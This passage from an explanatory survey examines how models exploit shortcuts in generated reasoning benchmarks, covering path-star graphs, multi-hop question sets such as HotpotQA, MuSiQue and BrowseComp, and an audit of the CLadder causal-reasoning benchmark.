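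But the procedure became harder to learn as the graphs grew. With network size fixed, the number of successful training runs out of 14 fell almost to zero. Larger networks did not reliably need less training to solve graphs of up to 31 points. Letting the model write out intermediate steps made the task easier, but it still struggled on larger graphs.

### When the training answers give the route away

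The usual way of training language models can also create a shortcut. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) used star-shaped graphs like those above, which they call path-star graphs, and asked models for the whole route from the center to the goal. Unlike the other experiments in this section, theirs used the same generator for training and test problems. The models were still right only about half the time with two paths leading from the center, and about a fifth of the time with five, as if they were choosing a path at random.

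The failure came from teacher-forcing, the standard method of showing the model the correct answer up to the point it has to predict. After the first step, each point on the route has only one link leading outward, so the model can predict the next point by looking up that link, without considering the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat works for every step except the first, and *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) points out that this leaves only one step in each training example for learning the actual search.

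Bachmann and Nagarajan confirmed this in two ways. When they chose the first step at random, most models followed that path to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. When they trained models to write the route backward from the goal, even small models learned the task, because there is only one way back to the center. Models can therefore learn poorly from a planted path even if every step is correct.

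The models that Saparov and colleagues trained on stars did learn something about choosing the first step, although that was the only step they had to predict. They were trained on thousands of times as many examples, and the spokes of their stars varied in length. The short spokes may have helped by giving the models easy problems to learn from first.

### Chains and cliques

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, explain why a model might learn a shortcut even when it could learn the correct method. They trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 points. Given a table of the links in a graph, the models had to determine whether any route connects each pair of points. They then tested the models on two unusual types of graph, one made of two separate chains of ten points and the other of two separate cliques,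 which are groups in which every point has a link to every other.

The models were nearly perfect on new random graphs but scored close to zero on chains and cliques. The near-zero score somewhat exaggerates the failure, because a graph counted as correct only if the model was right about all 190 pairs of points. The models had partly learned to treat two points as connected if both had many links. This shortcut usually works on random graphs, but in the two cliques every point has nine links, so it wrongly connects points in different cliques.

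Ye and colleagues proved that the longest route a simplified transformer with L layers and nonnegative weights can follow is 3^L steps. Two layers can therefore handle nine steps, exactly the length of a ten-point chain, and standard two-layer transformers had the same limit in their experiments. So the models that failed on chains were large enough to succeed. But some of the random training graphs had routes longer than nine steps. A two-layer network can't find those connections with the correct method, whereas counting links often gives the right answer, so training on these graphs favored the shortcut.

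When the researchers removed the training graphs with routes that were too long, the same kind of model learned a method that also worked on chains and cliques. Keeping a few of the long routes did no harm, but models trained on graphs that were too easy failed on longer routes that were within their capacity.

### What a change of generator can prove

These experiments are unusually good at identifying causes because SimpleLogic's vocabulary, sentence patterns, range of depths and correct procedure stay the same across generators. Two ordinary tests of reasoning differ in wording, subject and difficulty, any of which could explain why a model does better on one. The strongest evidence comes from changing the training data in a specific way and getting the predicted improvement, as Zhang and colleagues did with rule counts and Ye and colleagues did with long routes.

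A drop in performance between generators does not by itself show that a model used a shortcut. Saparov and colleagues trained a model on naive graphs, which included few problems with large lookaheads, and they attribute its failure to that scarcity. A model can also learn a correct method that works only up to a certain depth. To establish that a model relied on a shortcut, researchers need to identify the feature it used and change that feature alone.

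The other limitation is that these models are very small and specialized. The transformer of Saparov and colleagues has only 16 numbers in each hidden state. BERT had learned from ordinary text before its training on SimpleLogic, but it had to answer without writing out any steps. A current chatbot has much more general ability and may never have trained on the generator behind a particular test. If it hasn't, it can't have learned that generator's peculiarities from examples, although it could still detect general patterns, such as the effect of having more rules.

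### Models that write out their reasoning

Writing out intermediate steps does not by itself prevent these failures. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with about 380 million parameters to write out a search through a maze before giving a route. Its training mazes had exactly one route between any two open squares. It solved 79.9 percent of new mazes from the same generator and 83.2 percent from another that also allows only one route, but none from two generators that make cave-like mazes with loops. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, then raised its score on the original type of maze to 89.6 percent, but it still solved none of the cave-like mazes. In the other direction, a model trained on one type of cave-like maze solved 40.8 percent of the single-route mazes.

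A different kind of network did transfer between two maze generators. *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes a grid of cells that repeatedly update themselves according to their neighbors. After training on mazes from one generator, the network found a valid route through all 1,000 mazes from another, and the shortest route in 99.4 percent of them. Applying the same local rule to every cell probably suits this task because it makes the overall style of a maze harder to learn.

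The closest experiments on general-purpose language models involve theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. A typical question is where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on ExploreToM, a generated collection of such questions, and tested them on another collection, Hi-ToM. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning raised the larger model's score on ExploreToM from 62.0 to 94.3 percent, but its score on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6 to 35.3 percent. Two other training methods, both without written reasoning, gave similar results.

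This is weaker evidence than SimpleLogic, because the two collections differ in more than their generators. Hi-ToM also has a shortcut, since the answer is usually wherever the object was when the outermost person in the question (Nathan, in the example) left the scene. This rule alone answers 95 percent of questions correctly, so a lower score on Hi-ToM doesn't necessarily mean a model has become worse at understanding beliefs. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports a related warning sign. After reinforcement learning, a model did best on the most complex Hi-ToM questions, which it had not seen in training. When Zhong and colleagues trained on data in which they had found no shortcuts, reinforcement learning with written reasoning did improve results on other collections.

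The mix of easy and hard problems also matters for language models. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on systems of equations in which some variables depend on others, rewarding only the final answer. Trained only on problems at complexity level 15, the model solved 52.9 percent of new problems at that level. Trained on problems spread evenly across levels 1 to 15, it solved 96.2 percent. Even when trained only on levels 1 to 10, it solved 91.6 percent at level 15. On a simpler version with a single chain of variables, another language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as following the chain step by step, as intended. The researchers also proved that, for a one-layer transformer learning to follow chains, training succeeds with enough easy examples and takes exponentially long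 without them.

Training on generated puzzles can even help with different kinds of problems. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model received additional training on constraint puzzles and no mathematics. The share of hard olympiad problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16 to 36 percent. Artifacts of the puzzle generator can't easily explain this gain, because they would not help with olympiad problems. The gain may partly reflect more varied attempts, since one success in 32 was enough.

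For the largest reasoning models, outside researchers can change the test generator but not the training data. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested two models from early 2025, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on an existing set of random graphs. R1 found correct routes in 96 percent of cases and o3-mini in 99 percent. As with the naive generator, these graphs were easier than they looked, because their average lookahead was less than about 1.8. On graphs from a new generator with lookaheads of up to 800, accuracy eventually fell to almost zero. The researchers suggest that the models can't solve problems more complex than their training examples, but the researchers had no access to those examples. Models have also improved greatly since then. Repeating the SimpleLogic experiment at this scale would require training otherwise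 identical models on data from different generators, which few organizations besides the developers could afford.

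## Multi-hop questions answered without the hops

Researchers can test a model without retraining it by using an input-removal test, in which they delete information that the intended reasoning needs and see whether accuracy falls as expected. If a question is meant to need two facts and a solver does just as well with one, the solver didn't need both. Multi-hop questions suit this test because each comes with a record of the facts it is supposed to require.

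### Reading one paragraph at a time

HotpotQA, published in 2018, has about 113,000 questions. For most of them, a worker saw two linked Wikipedia paragraphs and was asked to write a question that needs both. In the usual version of the test, the solver receives those two paragraphs and eight distractors whose wording resembles the question.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a version of BERT that could not combine paragraphs. It read each question's ten paragraphs separately, proposed an answer from each, and kept the one from the paragraph that seemed most likely to contain an answer. It scored 67 on F1, which measures word overlap between the given and correct answers on a scale of 0 to 100. The best published system, which could combine paragraphs, scored about 70.

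Some questions have the same shortcut as the earlier one about Kurt Vonnegut's satirical novel. For example, one asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo protects, and only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal.

People can skip hops too. On 200 questions of this linked type, graduate students scored 87 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82 when the researchers hid one of the two supposedly necessary ones. The researchers also examined 100 such questions by hand and judged that only 27 required more than one hop. In 35, the distractors were too weak, as in the nature reserve question. Another 26 contained redundant clues. For example, one question describes the founder of Kaiser Ventures at length, though the company had only one founder. Eight needed only one fact, and the other four had wrong or ambiguous answers. Questions that compare two things were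 harder to answer from one paragraph. On those like "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?", the one-paragraph model did little better than chance.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, used a model that scored each sentence independently of the others. The top-scoring sentence contained the answer for 57 percent of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5 percent for a randomly chosen sentence. Finding the right sentence is easier than extracting the answer from it, so the 57 percent figure somewhat overstates the model's ability to answer the questions. They also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test with ten options. A model given only the question and the options got 68 percent right, and one also given the paragraphs got 70 percent. The wrong options were random names from the paragraphs, which probably made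 them easy to rule out.

Better distractors did not fully fix the problem. Min and colleagues chose new ones that were likely to mislead their one-paragraph model, and its score fell from 67 to 47. When they retrained it with distractors of the new kind, its score recovered to 60, even though it still read one paragraph at a time. The new distractors had removed the regularities that the first model relied on, but the retrained model learned to use others.

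Giving the solver all of Wikipedia lowered the one-paragraph model's score to 38, this time because the search step often failed to find the right paragraphs. Adding the two right paragraphs to 500 that the search had found raised the score to 53. A larger collection makes shortcuts harder, but it also makes the test depend on search.

### Testing whether a model connects the facts

When a model that can read only one paragraph answers multi-hop questions correctly, its success shows that a shortcut exists. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, devised a test that works on any model to find out how far ordinary models might rely on the shortcut. They call this reliance disconnected reasoning, or DiRe.

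Let C be the paragraphs given with a question, and F the facts among them that support the answer. A model meets the DiRe condition if F can be split into two nonempty parts, F₁ and F₂, so that a trivial combination of the model's output on C without F₁ and its output on C without F₂ gives the right result. For answers, the trivial combination is to keep the one the model is more confident in.

In their example, the question is, in effect, which country became independent when the Cold War began. The two supporting facts are that the Cold War began in 1947 and that India became independent in 1947, so each part of F is a single fact. Suppose that without the Cold War fact, the model answers "India" with 80 percent confidence, because no other paragraph mentions a country becoming independent. Without the India fact, it makes some other guess with 20 percent confidence. The more confident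 answer is "India", which is correct, so the model meets the condition. It never had both facts at once, so it can't have connected them. With three supporting facts there are three ways to divide them, and with four there are seven, and the model only has to succeed on one of these divisions.

The researchers applied this method to XLNet, a large language model of the time, which scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA. They attributed only 17.5 of those points to connecting facts, about the same as for a much simpler, older model. To check the method, they also tried it on a model that could read only one paragraph at a time, and the method correctly classified nearly all of that model's score as disconnected.

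The 17.5 points are best understood as what disconnected reasoning can't explain. The other 54.4 points are ambiguous. A model that normally connects the two dates would also say "India" if someone deleted the Cold War paragraph and demanded an answer, because India is the only candidate left. Srikanth and Rudinger pointed out this difference between a shortcut that a model could take and one that it does take.

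A second test in the same paper partly closes this gap by letting the model mark a question as unanswerable. Each question appears in three versions, one with both facts and two with one fact missing. The model gets credit only if it correctly marks all three as answerable or unanswerable and answers the first correctly. A solver that looks for any newly independent country can't detect that the Cold War paragraph is missing. XLNet trained to answer by disconnected reasoning scored 40.7 on this test, down from 59.8.

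Trivedi and colleagues also concede a limitation that has become much more important since 2020. If a model already knows when the Cold War began, it can connect that date to India's independence without the paragraph, and the DiRe test will wrongly count this as disconnected reasoning.

### Building questions that resist shortcuts

The same four researchers then built MuSiQue to try to prevent this problem. They took single-fact questions from five existing collections, discarded any that looked like errors, joined the rest using the rules described earlier, and filtered out pairs in which a model could skip a hop.

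The two-hop question "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" had to pass two checks. The first check tested whether models could answer "Who was the first President of Namibia?" without any paragraphs to read. If they usually could, the question was rejected as a first hop. The second check gave models "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" with the name hidden, along with the right paragraph and nine distractors. If they still answered "Hifikepunye Pohamba", the second hop didn't depend on the first. Only about a quarter of the candidate second hops passed, compared with three-quarters of the first hops.

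The program then linked the surviving pairs into chains and branching structures, and workers wrote each one as a natural question. The resulting dataset contains 24,814 questions: 16,899 with two hops, 5,910 with three and 2,005 with four. Each comes with 20 paragraphs. The distractors answer other single-fact questions in the pool, so a paragraph doesn't stand out just because it could answer such a question.

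A one-paragraph model that scores 64.8 F1 on HotpotQA scores only 32.0 on MuSiQue, according to Trivedi and colleagues. People's scores differ much less, at 84.5 and 78.0, so more obscure questions alone don't explain the model's drop. To find out which of MuSiQue's precautions against shortcuts mattered, the researchers left them out one at a time. Without the filter for skipped hops, the one-paragraph model's score rose to 59.2. It rose to 85.1 when they split the questions into training and test sets at random, which let the same single-fact questions, answers and paragraphs appear in both. With that random split, even a model that never saw the question scored 69.5, so much of what looks like skipping hops can be memory of the training set.

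One system that explicitly works through the hops one by one scored 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop. In the simple model described earlier, where a solver gets each hop right with probability p, the two-hop score implies a p of about 0.76 and predicts scores of 44 for three hops and 34 for four, which roughly match the actual scores. Another system, which produced its answer in one pass, scored about 42 however many hops there were. The model predicts a constant score for a solver that skips to the last hop, though these are F1 scores rather than probabilities, and longer questions may differ in other ways.

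MuSiQue's filters could remove only the shortcuts that the researchers' models could exploit and the first hops that those models could answer from memory. Newer language models have memorized far more facts.

### Questions that require a search

Search agents are language models that can query a search engine and open the results. A common test for them is BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in 2025. *LAKEQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that BrowseComp's creators worked backward, starting with a known fact as the answer and adding constraints until nothing else fit. One question, for example, describes a learning institution partly through a three-day event it held in 2002 and its graduation ceremony in 2003. Checking a proposed answer against such clues is easy, but there is no obvious place to start looking for one.

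The authors checked that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer to each question, and that leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and OpenAI's own research agent, failed to find it. They added constraints to any question that another person solved within ten minutes. These checks show that the questions were hard for particular people and models in 2025, but they can't establish that a later model will have to search.

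Success on BrowseComp depends much more on finding documents than on reasoning about them. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaced the open web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents and identified the ones that support the answers to 830 of the questions. GPT-4.1, a model that does not reason at length before answering, got 14.6 percent right when it had to find the documents by keyword search. It got 93.5 percent right when the researchers gave it all the supporting documents. The hops that make BrowseComp hard are therefore mostly search steps, which a model can skip if it already knows the facts.

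The collection also makes a new input-removal test possible, because a researcher who knows which documents support an answer can delete them.

### What search agents already know

*LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) combines this test with three others. It examines whether agents find answers by searching or use the web to confirm what they already suspect.

The first tests were closed-book, meaning that models answered without tools. A question counted as solved if any of four attempts was correct. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5 percent of questions this way and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 20.4 percent. Models also did well on three other tests of tool-using agents, and the average across all combinations of model and test was 38.9 percent. These results don't show whether a model had broad knowledge or had seen a leaked answer key, but either one lets a model skip the search.

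For the next test, the researchers removed every document that supported an answer from the fixed collection and left the irrelevant and misleading ones. Six models could search as usual but could never find a document confirming the correct answer. On average they solved 6.2 percent of the questions, compared with 26.1 percent when they had no tools.

| Model | No tools | Search without supporting documents | BrowseComp, normal search | LiveBrowseComp, normal search |
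|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% | 59.0% | 28.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% | 68.0% | 33.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% | 60.4% | 28.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% | 60.6% | 30.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% | 62.4% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% | 61.4% | 38.3% |

The first two columns of results count success in any of four attempts, and the last two give the average over four attempts.

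The researchers also traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries drew on the model's own reasoning rather than a document it had retrieved, and the share passed 60 percent late in the search. When a search found a supporting document, the model used it within the next three rounds only 25 to 32 percent of the time.

Finally, they wrote 335 new questions that nobody could answer from older information, because each depends on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days. The facts come from databases of news, films, video games, software flaws, sports matches and earthquakes, and the researchers excluded events that had received wide attention. One question, built from an eight-minute documentary from March 2026, describes the film by its themes and its two production companies, one of which is named after a budgeting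 method of the 1970s. Three people tried each question, and the researchers dropped any questions that anyone solved within 30 minutes.

Without tools, every model solved fewer than 2 percent of these questions. With tools, eleven models scored between 28.0 and 43.2 percent, compared with 51.4 to 77.3 percent on BrowseComp. The study's summary puts the drop from BrowseComp at roughly 25 to 40 points, but the detailed results show a wider range, from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0, with an average of about 29.

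The new questions were about as hard for people as the BrowseComp ones. A separate group tried questions from both sets with only web search, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30 percent of the BrowseComp questions and 31 percent of the new ones, and took about the same time on both sets.

### How much of this is memory?

The researchers call the pattern "intrinsic knowledge dependence" and conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses. The four tests support this conclusion to different degrees.

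Based on the closed-book scores, memory could explain a good part of the BrowseComp results, but search still adds a lot. With tools, the share of questions that MiniMax M2.5 solved at least once in four attempts rose by 28.5 points, to 73.0 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro's share rose by 49.4 points, to 69.8 percent. More than two-thirds of the questions DeepSeek solved with tools were ones it had not solved from memory.

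The fall from 26.1 to 6.2 percent is the most striking result and the hardest to interpret. Chen and colleagues had collected the remaining documents by searching for parts of each question, so many match some of the clues but point to the wrong answer. A careful human researcher might also abandon a correct hunch if every available source seemed to favor something else. The instructions also differed. Under the closed-book prompt, models had to commit to their best educated guess when uncertain, whereas under the standard search prompt they had to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that found no support and declined to name its guess was following instructions, but it was scored the same as an agent that gave a wrong answer.

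Two further conditions would distinguish between these explanations. In one, the search tool would return nothing, which would remove the misleading documents. In the other, the documents would stay the same, but the prompt would ask for a best guess. If scores stayed near 6 percent in both, the most likely cause would be failing to find confirmation.

The result also counts against a simple version of the memory explanation, in which agents trust their memory and ignore what they find when they search. Such agents would have kept most of their 26 percent. The agents tested gave up correct answers when the search did not support them, so they gave the search results considerable weight.

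The analysis of queries is similarly ambiguous. A deduction from two retrieved documents would first appear in the model's reasoning, so the method would attribute it to the model, just as it would a guess from memory. People also search by forming a hypothesis and looking for evidence for or against it. The agents' low rate of using supporting documents is clearer evidence of a problem, because ignoring the right document is a mistake under any strategy.

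The questions about recent facts give the best evidence because they change what the models can know while keeping the difficulty for people about the same. Agents finished many BrowseComp questions in very few steps, as if checking an answer they already had in mind, but they rarely did so on the new questions.

Even so, lost knowledge may not account for the whole drop of about 29 points. If it did, the models that had known the most should have lost the most. MiniMax M2.5 solved about twice as many questions from memory as the other five models in the table, but its loss of 32.4 points is close to theirs, and GLM 5.1 lost slightly more. Recent and obscure facts may also be harder to reach through the one search service the agents used, and the human comparison doesn't rule this out unless people searched with the same tool. The ranking of models changed less than the study suggests. The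 rank correlation, where 1 would mean the same order, was 0.74 between BrowseComp and the new questions and 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart.

Even without their memory to rely on, eight of the eleven agents scored above the 31 percent that people achieved on the new questions. The agents can search about as well as patient, trained people, and their much larger lead on BrowseComp probably comes in large part from what they already knew.

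Whether that makes the BrowseComp score misleading depends on what it is supposed to measure. Guessing and then verifying is a good way to find answers, so someone who only wants correct answers to questions like BrowseComp's has no reason to discount the score. But it is misleading as a measure of how well an agent will find things it could not have guessed, such as the contents of a company's private files or last week's court filings.

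### Hops in the question and steps for the solver

In all of these tests, the hop count describes how the author built the question, but the number of steps needed to answer it also depends on what the solver knows. Someone who knows nothing about Namibia needs two facts to say who succeeded its first president. Someone who remembers that Sam Nujoma was the first president needs one more, and someone who remembers that Pohamba was the second needs none. A model might also join two remembered facts internally, without writing down either hop.

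The count can vary even between solvers who know the same facts. Wang and colleagues use the example of a question asking for the spouse of the 44th president of the United States. A solver can identify the president and then his wife, or look up a list of first ladies. To compare tests fairly, they asked annotators to consider every way of breaking a question down and report the shortest. This prevents an author from inflating the count with a roundabout route, but it still assumes that the solver has to look up every fact.

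For obscure material, that assumption is often close enough to true. Wang and colleagues' own test, LakeQA, draws mostly on US government data files and averages 13 documents per question. All the models they tested did worse as the number of required documents rose, as one would expect if they really had to find each one. The best model on the full test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 33 percent of the questions correctly.

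Some test-makers now check whether questions can be answered without the intermediate steps. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) gives question writers a checklist that includes testing whether the first and last clues alone reveal the answer. For *T-Search* (2026), a set of search questions about the Russian web, GPT-5.4 attempted each question from memory and then with a single search. Writers had to revise any question it solved either way, and the final set has only 324 of about 1,100 candidates.

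These closed-book checks apply only to the model tested. A model with later training data may know facts that GPT-5.4 did not, and the 90-day facts in LiveBrowseComp will eventually enter training data too. To keep treating scores on these tests as evidence of searching, testers would need to repeat the closed-book condition for each new model and report the results with and without search.

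## The audit of the CLadder causal reasoning benchmark

When a program generates test questions, researchers can check its code for anything that gives the answers away. In October 2026, Clarke and colleagues published such an audit of CLadder, a generator of questions about cause and effect that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. Researchers have used CLadder questions to test language models in more than 20 other studies, and some treat high scores as evidence that the models can reason formally about causes. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have more likely learned superficial patterns from the generator's published output. They present strong evidence that such patterns exist, but much weaker evidence that leading models depend on them.

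### What the questions require

CLadder's program samples a small causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, together with some probabilities and one of ten question types. It uses templates to turn these into a paragraph of English, and it computes a yes-or-no answer. The question types cover three levels of causal reasoning that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes: association (what tends to occur together), intervention (what would happen if someone changed something) and counterfactuals (what would have happened if something had been different). Each paragraph includes an instruction to imagine a "self-contained, hypothetical world", so outside knowledge should not matter.

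One type concerns the average treatment effect, which is how much an outcome's probability would change if everyone received a treatment rather than no one. In an invented example in a similar style, a medicine affects recovery, and age affects both recovery and whether people take the medicine. Among younger people, 60 percent recover without the medicine and 75 percent with it. Among older people, the figures are 20 and 30 percent. Older people make up 40 percent of the population. The question is whether taking the medicine will increase the chance of recovery.

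Age is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. If older people take the medicine more often, comparing everyone who takes it with everyone who doesn't would mix up the effects of medicine and age. The proper method is to average the recovery rates of the age groups, weighted by group size. If everyone took the medicine, 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 30 = 57 percent would recover. If nobody did, 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44 percent would. The medicine raises the recovery rate by 13 percentage points, so the answer is yes.

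The shortcut uses only the first two probabilities, 60 and 75. The second is larger and the question contains the word "increase", so the answer is again yes. The shortcut ignores the figures for older people. If the medicine cut their recovery rate from 80 to 30 percent, the average effect would be a loss of 11 points, and the shortcut would still give yes. But Clarke and colleagues found that it almost always works on CLadder's treatment-effect questions, including some with as many as seven probabilities. It works almost as reliably on questions about the effect of a treatment on the people who received it.

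Comparing two probabilities is the correct method when nothing confounds the treatment and the outcome, and the solver then needs the graph only to confirm that there is no confounding. In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe another generator, UniCo. Before they added controls, a simple comparison correctly solved 73.5 percent of UniCo's treatment-effect questions.

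Yes-or-no answers also make rough methods look better. One UniCo question asks how much deploying a dust collector on a research aircraft changes the chance of getting useful data. The right answer is a fall of 12.0 points. Comparing flights with and without the collector, while ignoring another instrument that affects both its use and the data, gives a fall of 8.1 points. That answer would be wrong on UniCo but would earn full credit on a question that asked only whether the chance goes up or down.

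### What a simple program can learn

Clarke and colleagues found several other patterns in CLadder's code. The clearest is in the questions about collider bias. A collider is a variable with two separate causes, and looking only at cases where it has a certain value can make those causes appear related. For example, if a school admits students for either talent or wealth, the two may be correlated among its students even though neither affects the other. CLadder's questions describe such a correlation and ask whether one cause affects the other. The correct answer is always no, unless the question is worded with "not affect", in which case it is always yes. A solver can therefore get all of these questions right by checking for the word "not", without understanding colliders.

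In the easy version of the published data, the story that supplies the variable names also often reveals the answer, because the effects in all 37 ordinary stories have consistent directions. The hard version reverses the directions. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, scored 94.2 percent on the easy version and 94.5 percent on the hard one, so it can't have relied on one remembered direction for each story.

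To measure how well such patterns predict the answers, the researchers generated 9,866 new questions and trained a random forest on them, testing it on questions left out of its training. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of simple tests. Its inputs here were surface features of each question: its length, its first, second and last probabilities, how these compared in size, and whether it contained phrases such as "more likely". The random forest got 86.8 percent of the questions right without any representation of the causal graph.

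| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5 without reasoning | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Effect on the treated | 99.0% | 81.6% | 88.6% |
| Overall probability | 93.8% | 82.8% | 98.9% |
| Correlation | 90.4% | 70.5% | 94.2% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% |

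The forest's score shows that a solver that has seen enough CLadder questions with their answers can use shortcuts. It doesn't show that language models do, and the results by question type give some reason to doubt that they do. A model that had learned CLadder's patterns should find the collider questions easiest, because one word determines the answer. Yet even with reasoning, GPT-5.2 got only 58.6 percent of them right and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol 69.7 percent.

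On deterministic counterfactuals, which ask what would have happened under fixed rules, the forest did no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94.0 percent right. On treatment effects, the forest missed about 38 of 1,200 questions and GPT-5.5 with reasoning missed about 5, so GPT-5.5 must have correctly answered at least 33 of the questions the forest missed. Reasoning helped GPT-5.5 much more on correlation questions than on treatment effects, where it had little room to improve. The forest's shortcuts can't explain these results, though a language model may know shortcuts that the forest lacks.

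### Why an earlier check missed the patterns

Pacchiardi and colleagues had already tested 19 benchmarks for surface clues and, according to the audit, found CLadder among the least susceptible. Both studies' findings can be right because their programs used different features and combined them differently.

The earlier study used logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights. For CLadder, the best features in development were counts of single words and of neighboring word pairs. None of these features indicates which of two probabilities is larger. Even if one did, adding weights would not be enough. Suppose half the treatment-effect questions say "increase" and half say "decrease", and in each half the second probability is larger as often as it is smaller. Neither the word nor which probability is larger predicts the answer alone, but together they almost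 determine it. A decision tree can use the combination by testing one and then the other.

Jin and colleagues had also replaced the nouns in CLadder questions with nonsense words and found almost no change in models' scores. This is evidence that the models' success did not come from the story names, but the questions kept their numbers and direction words, so the models could still have relied on those.

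### Training on CLadder's answers

Clarke and colleagues then trained four openly available models, ranging from 3 to 32 billion parameters, whose earlier training probably did not include CLadder. The models at first scored between 52.1 and 63.9 percent on the new questions. After training on 2,000 published questions with their answers, all four scored above 80 percent, and after 16,000, above 94 percent. They improved at about the same rate despite their different sizes, which the researchers take as a sign that they were learning superficial features. But training on answers could also have taught them to do the right calculation, and their final scores were well above the forest's.

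The low starting scores also depend on how the researchers ran the test. On CLadder's published questions, Dai and colleagues report 74.2 percent for OLMo-3-7B and 78.0 percent for OLMo-3.1-32B, compared with 55.3 and 63.9 percent in the audit. The most likely reason is that the models wrote out their work in Dai and colleagues' test. If the audit is right that these models had little or no exposure to CLadder, they can answer about three-quarters of its questions without having learned its patterns.

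Other results from Dai and colleagues support the audit's warning about what a CLadder score means. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on two data sets. One, CDCR, reuses CLadder questions, and the other comes from UniCo.

| Test | Before training | After CDCR | After UniCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder | 71.2 | 82.0 | 79.0 |
| CaLM, another causal reasoning test | 59.3 | 46.3 | 70.3 |
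| Counterfactual questions about code | 59.3 | 32.4 | 76.7 |

The two trained models differ by only 3 points on CLadder but by 24 and 44 points on the other tests. Someone who looked only at CLadder would prefer the model that had become worse at related problems. The UniCo result also shows that a model can improve on CLadder by training on causal reasoning questions from other sources.

### Deleting the graph and the numbers

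The audit first removed the statement of background conditions, the causal graph, or both, which lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Clarke and colleagues argue that formal causal reasoning needs this information, so a model that does equally well without it is probably not using formal causal reasoning.

A competent solver could often manage without the graph, though. Questions about overall probabilities need only arithmetic. In the medicine example, a solver could still infer from the recovery rates for each age group that it should adjust for age. When a question gives only two recovery rates, a solver would naturally assume that nothing else matters. Such assumptions will usually be right, because the generator tends to supply the numbers that the intended calculation needs. A better test of whether solvers use the graph would keep the numbers and change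 the graph so that the correct answer changes.

In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) added a sentence to CLadder questions that overrides one of the original facts, so the solver has to recalculate. The best models they tested from three families lost about 20 percent in accuracy. Those models are now old, and the altered questions require an extra step, but the loss suggests that the models' original scores overstated how flexibly they could reason.

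Clarke and colleagues also removed the first probability, the second, or all of them, which makes the answer impossible to calculate. Accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above the 50 percent they expected from guessing. That expectation is too low when one probability remains. Suppose a question compares two probabilities, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, and the solver sees only that the first is 15 percent. The second is probably larger. Across all such questions, guessing this way would be right 75 percent of the time, with no knowledge of the generator.

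This explanation fails when all the numbers are removed. The collider questions can be answered without them, but they make up only 4 percent of the set and could add about 2 points. Ordinary knowledge may contribute more. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a model may not follow the instruction to imagine a hypothetical world. A model that answers as if medicines help people recover would often be correct in stories that follow common sense. Patterns learned from CLadder could also lead to correct guesses. Allowing "not enough information" as an answer would show whether models detect that the numbers are missing.

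Last, the researchers deleted single tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and asked GPT-5.2 each version of a question 100 times. It always answered one question correctly, but was almost always wrong after they removed "hard" from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question correctly only 8 percent of the time, and removing any one of several tokens that looked unimportant raised that to almost 100 percent.

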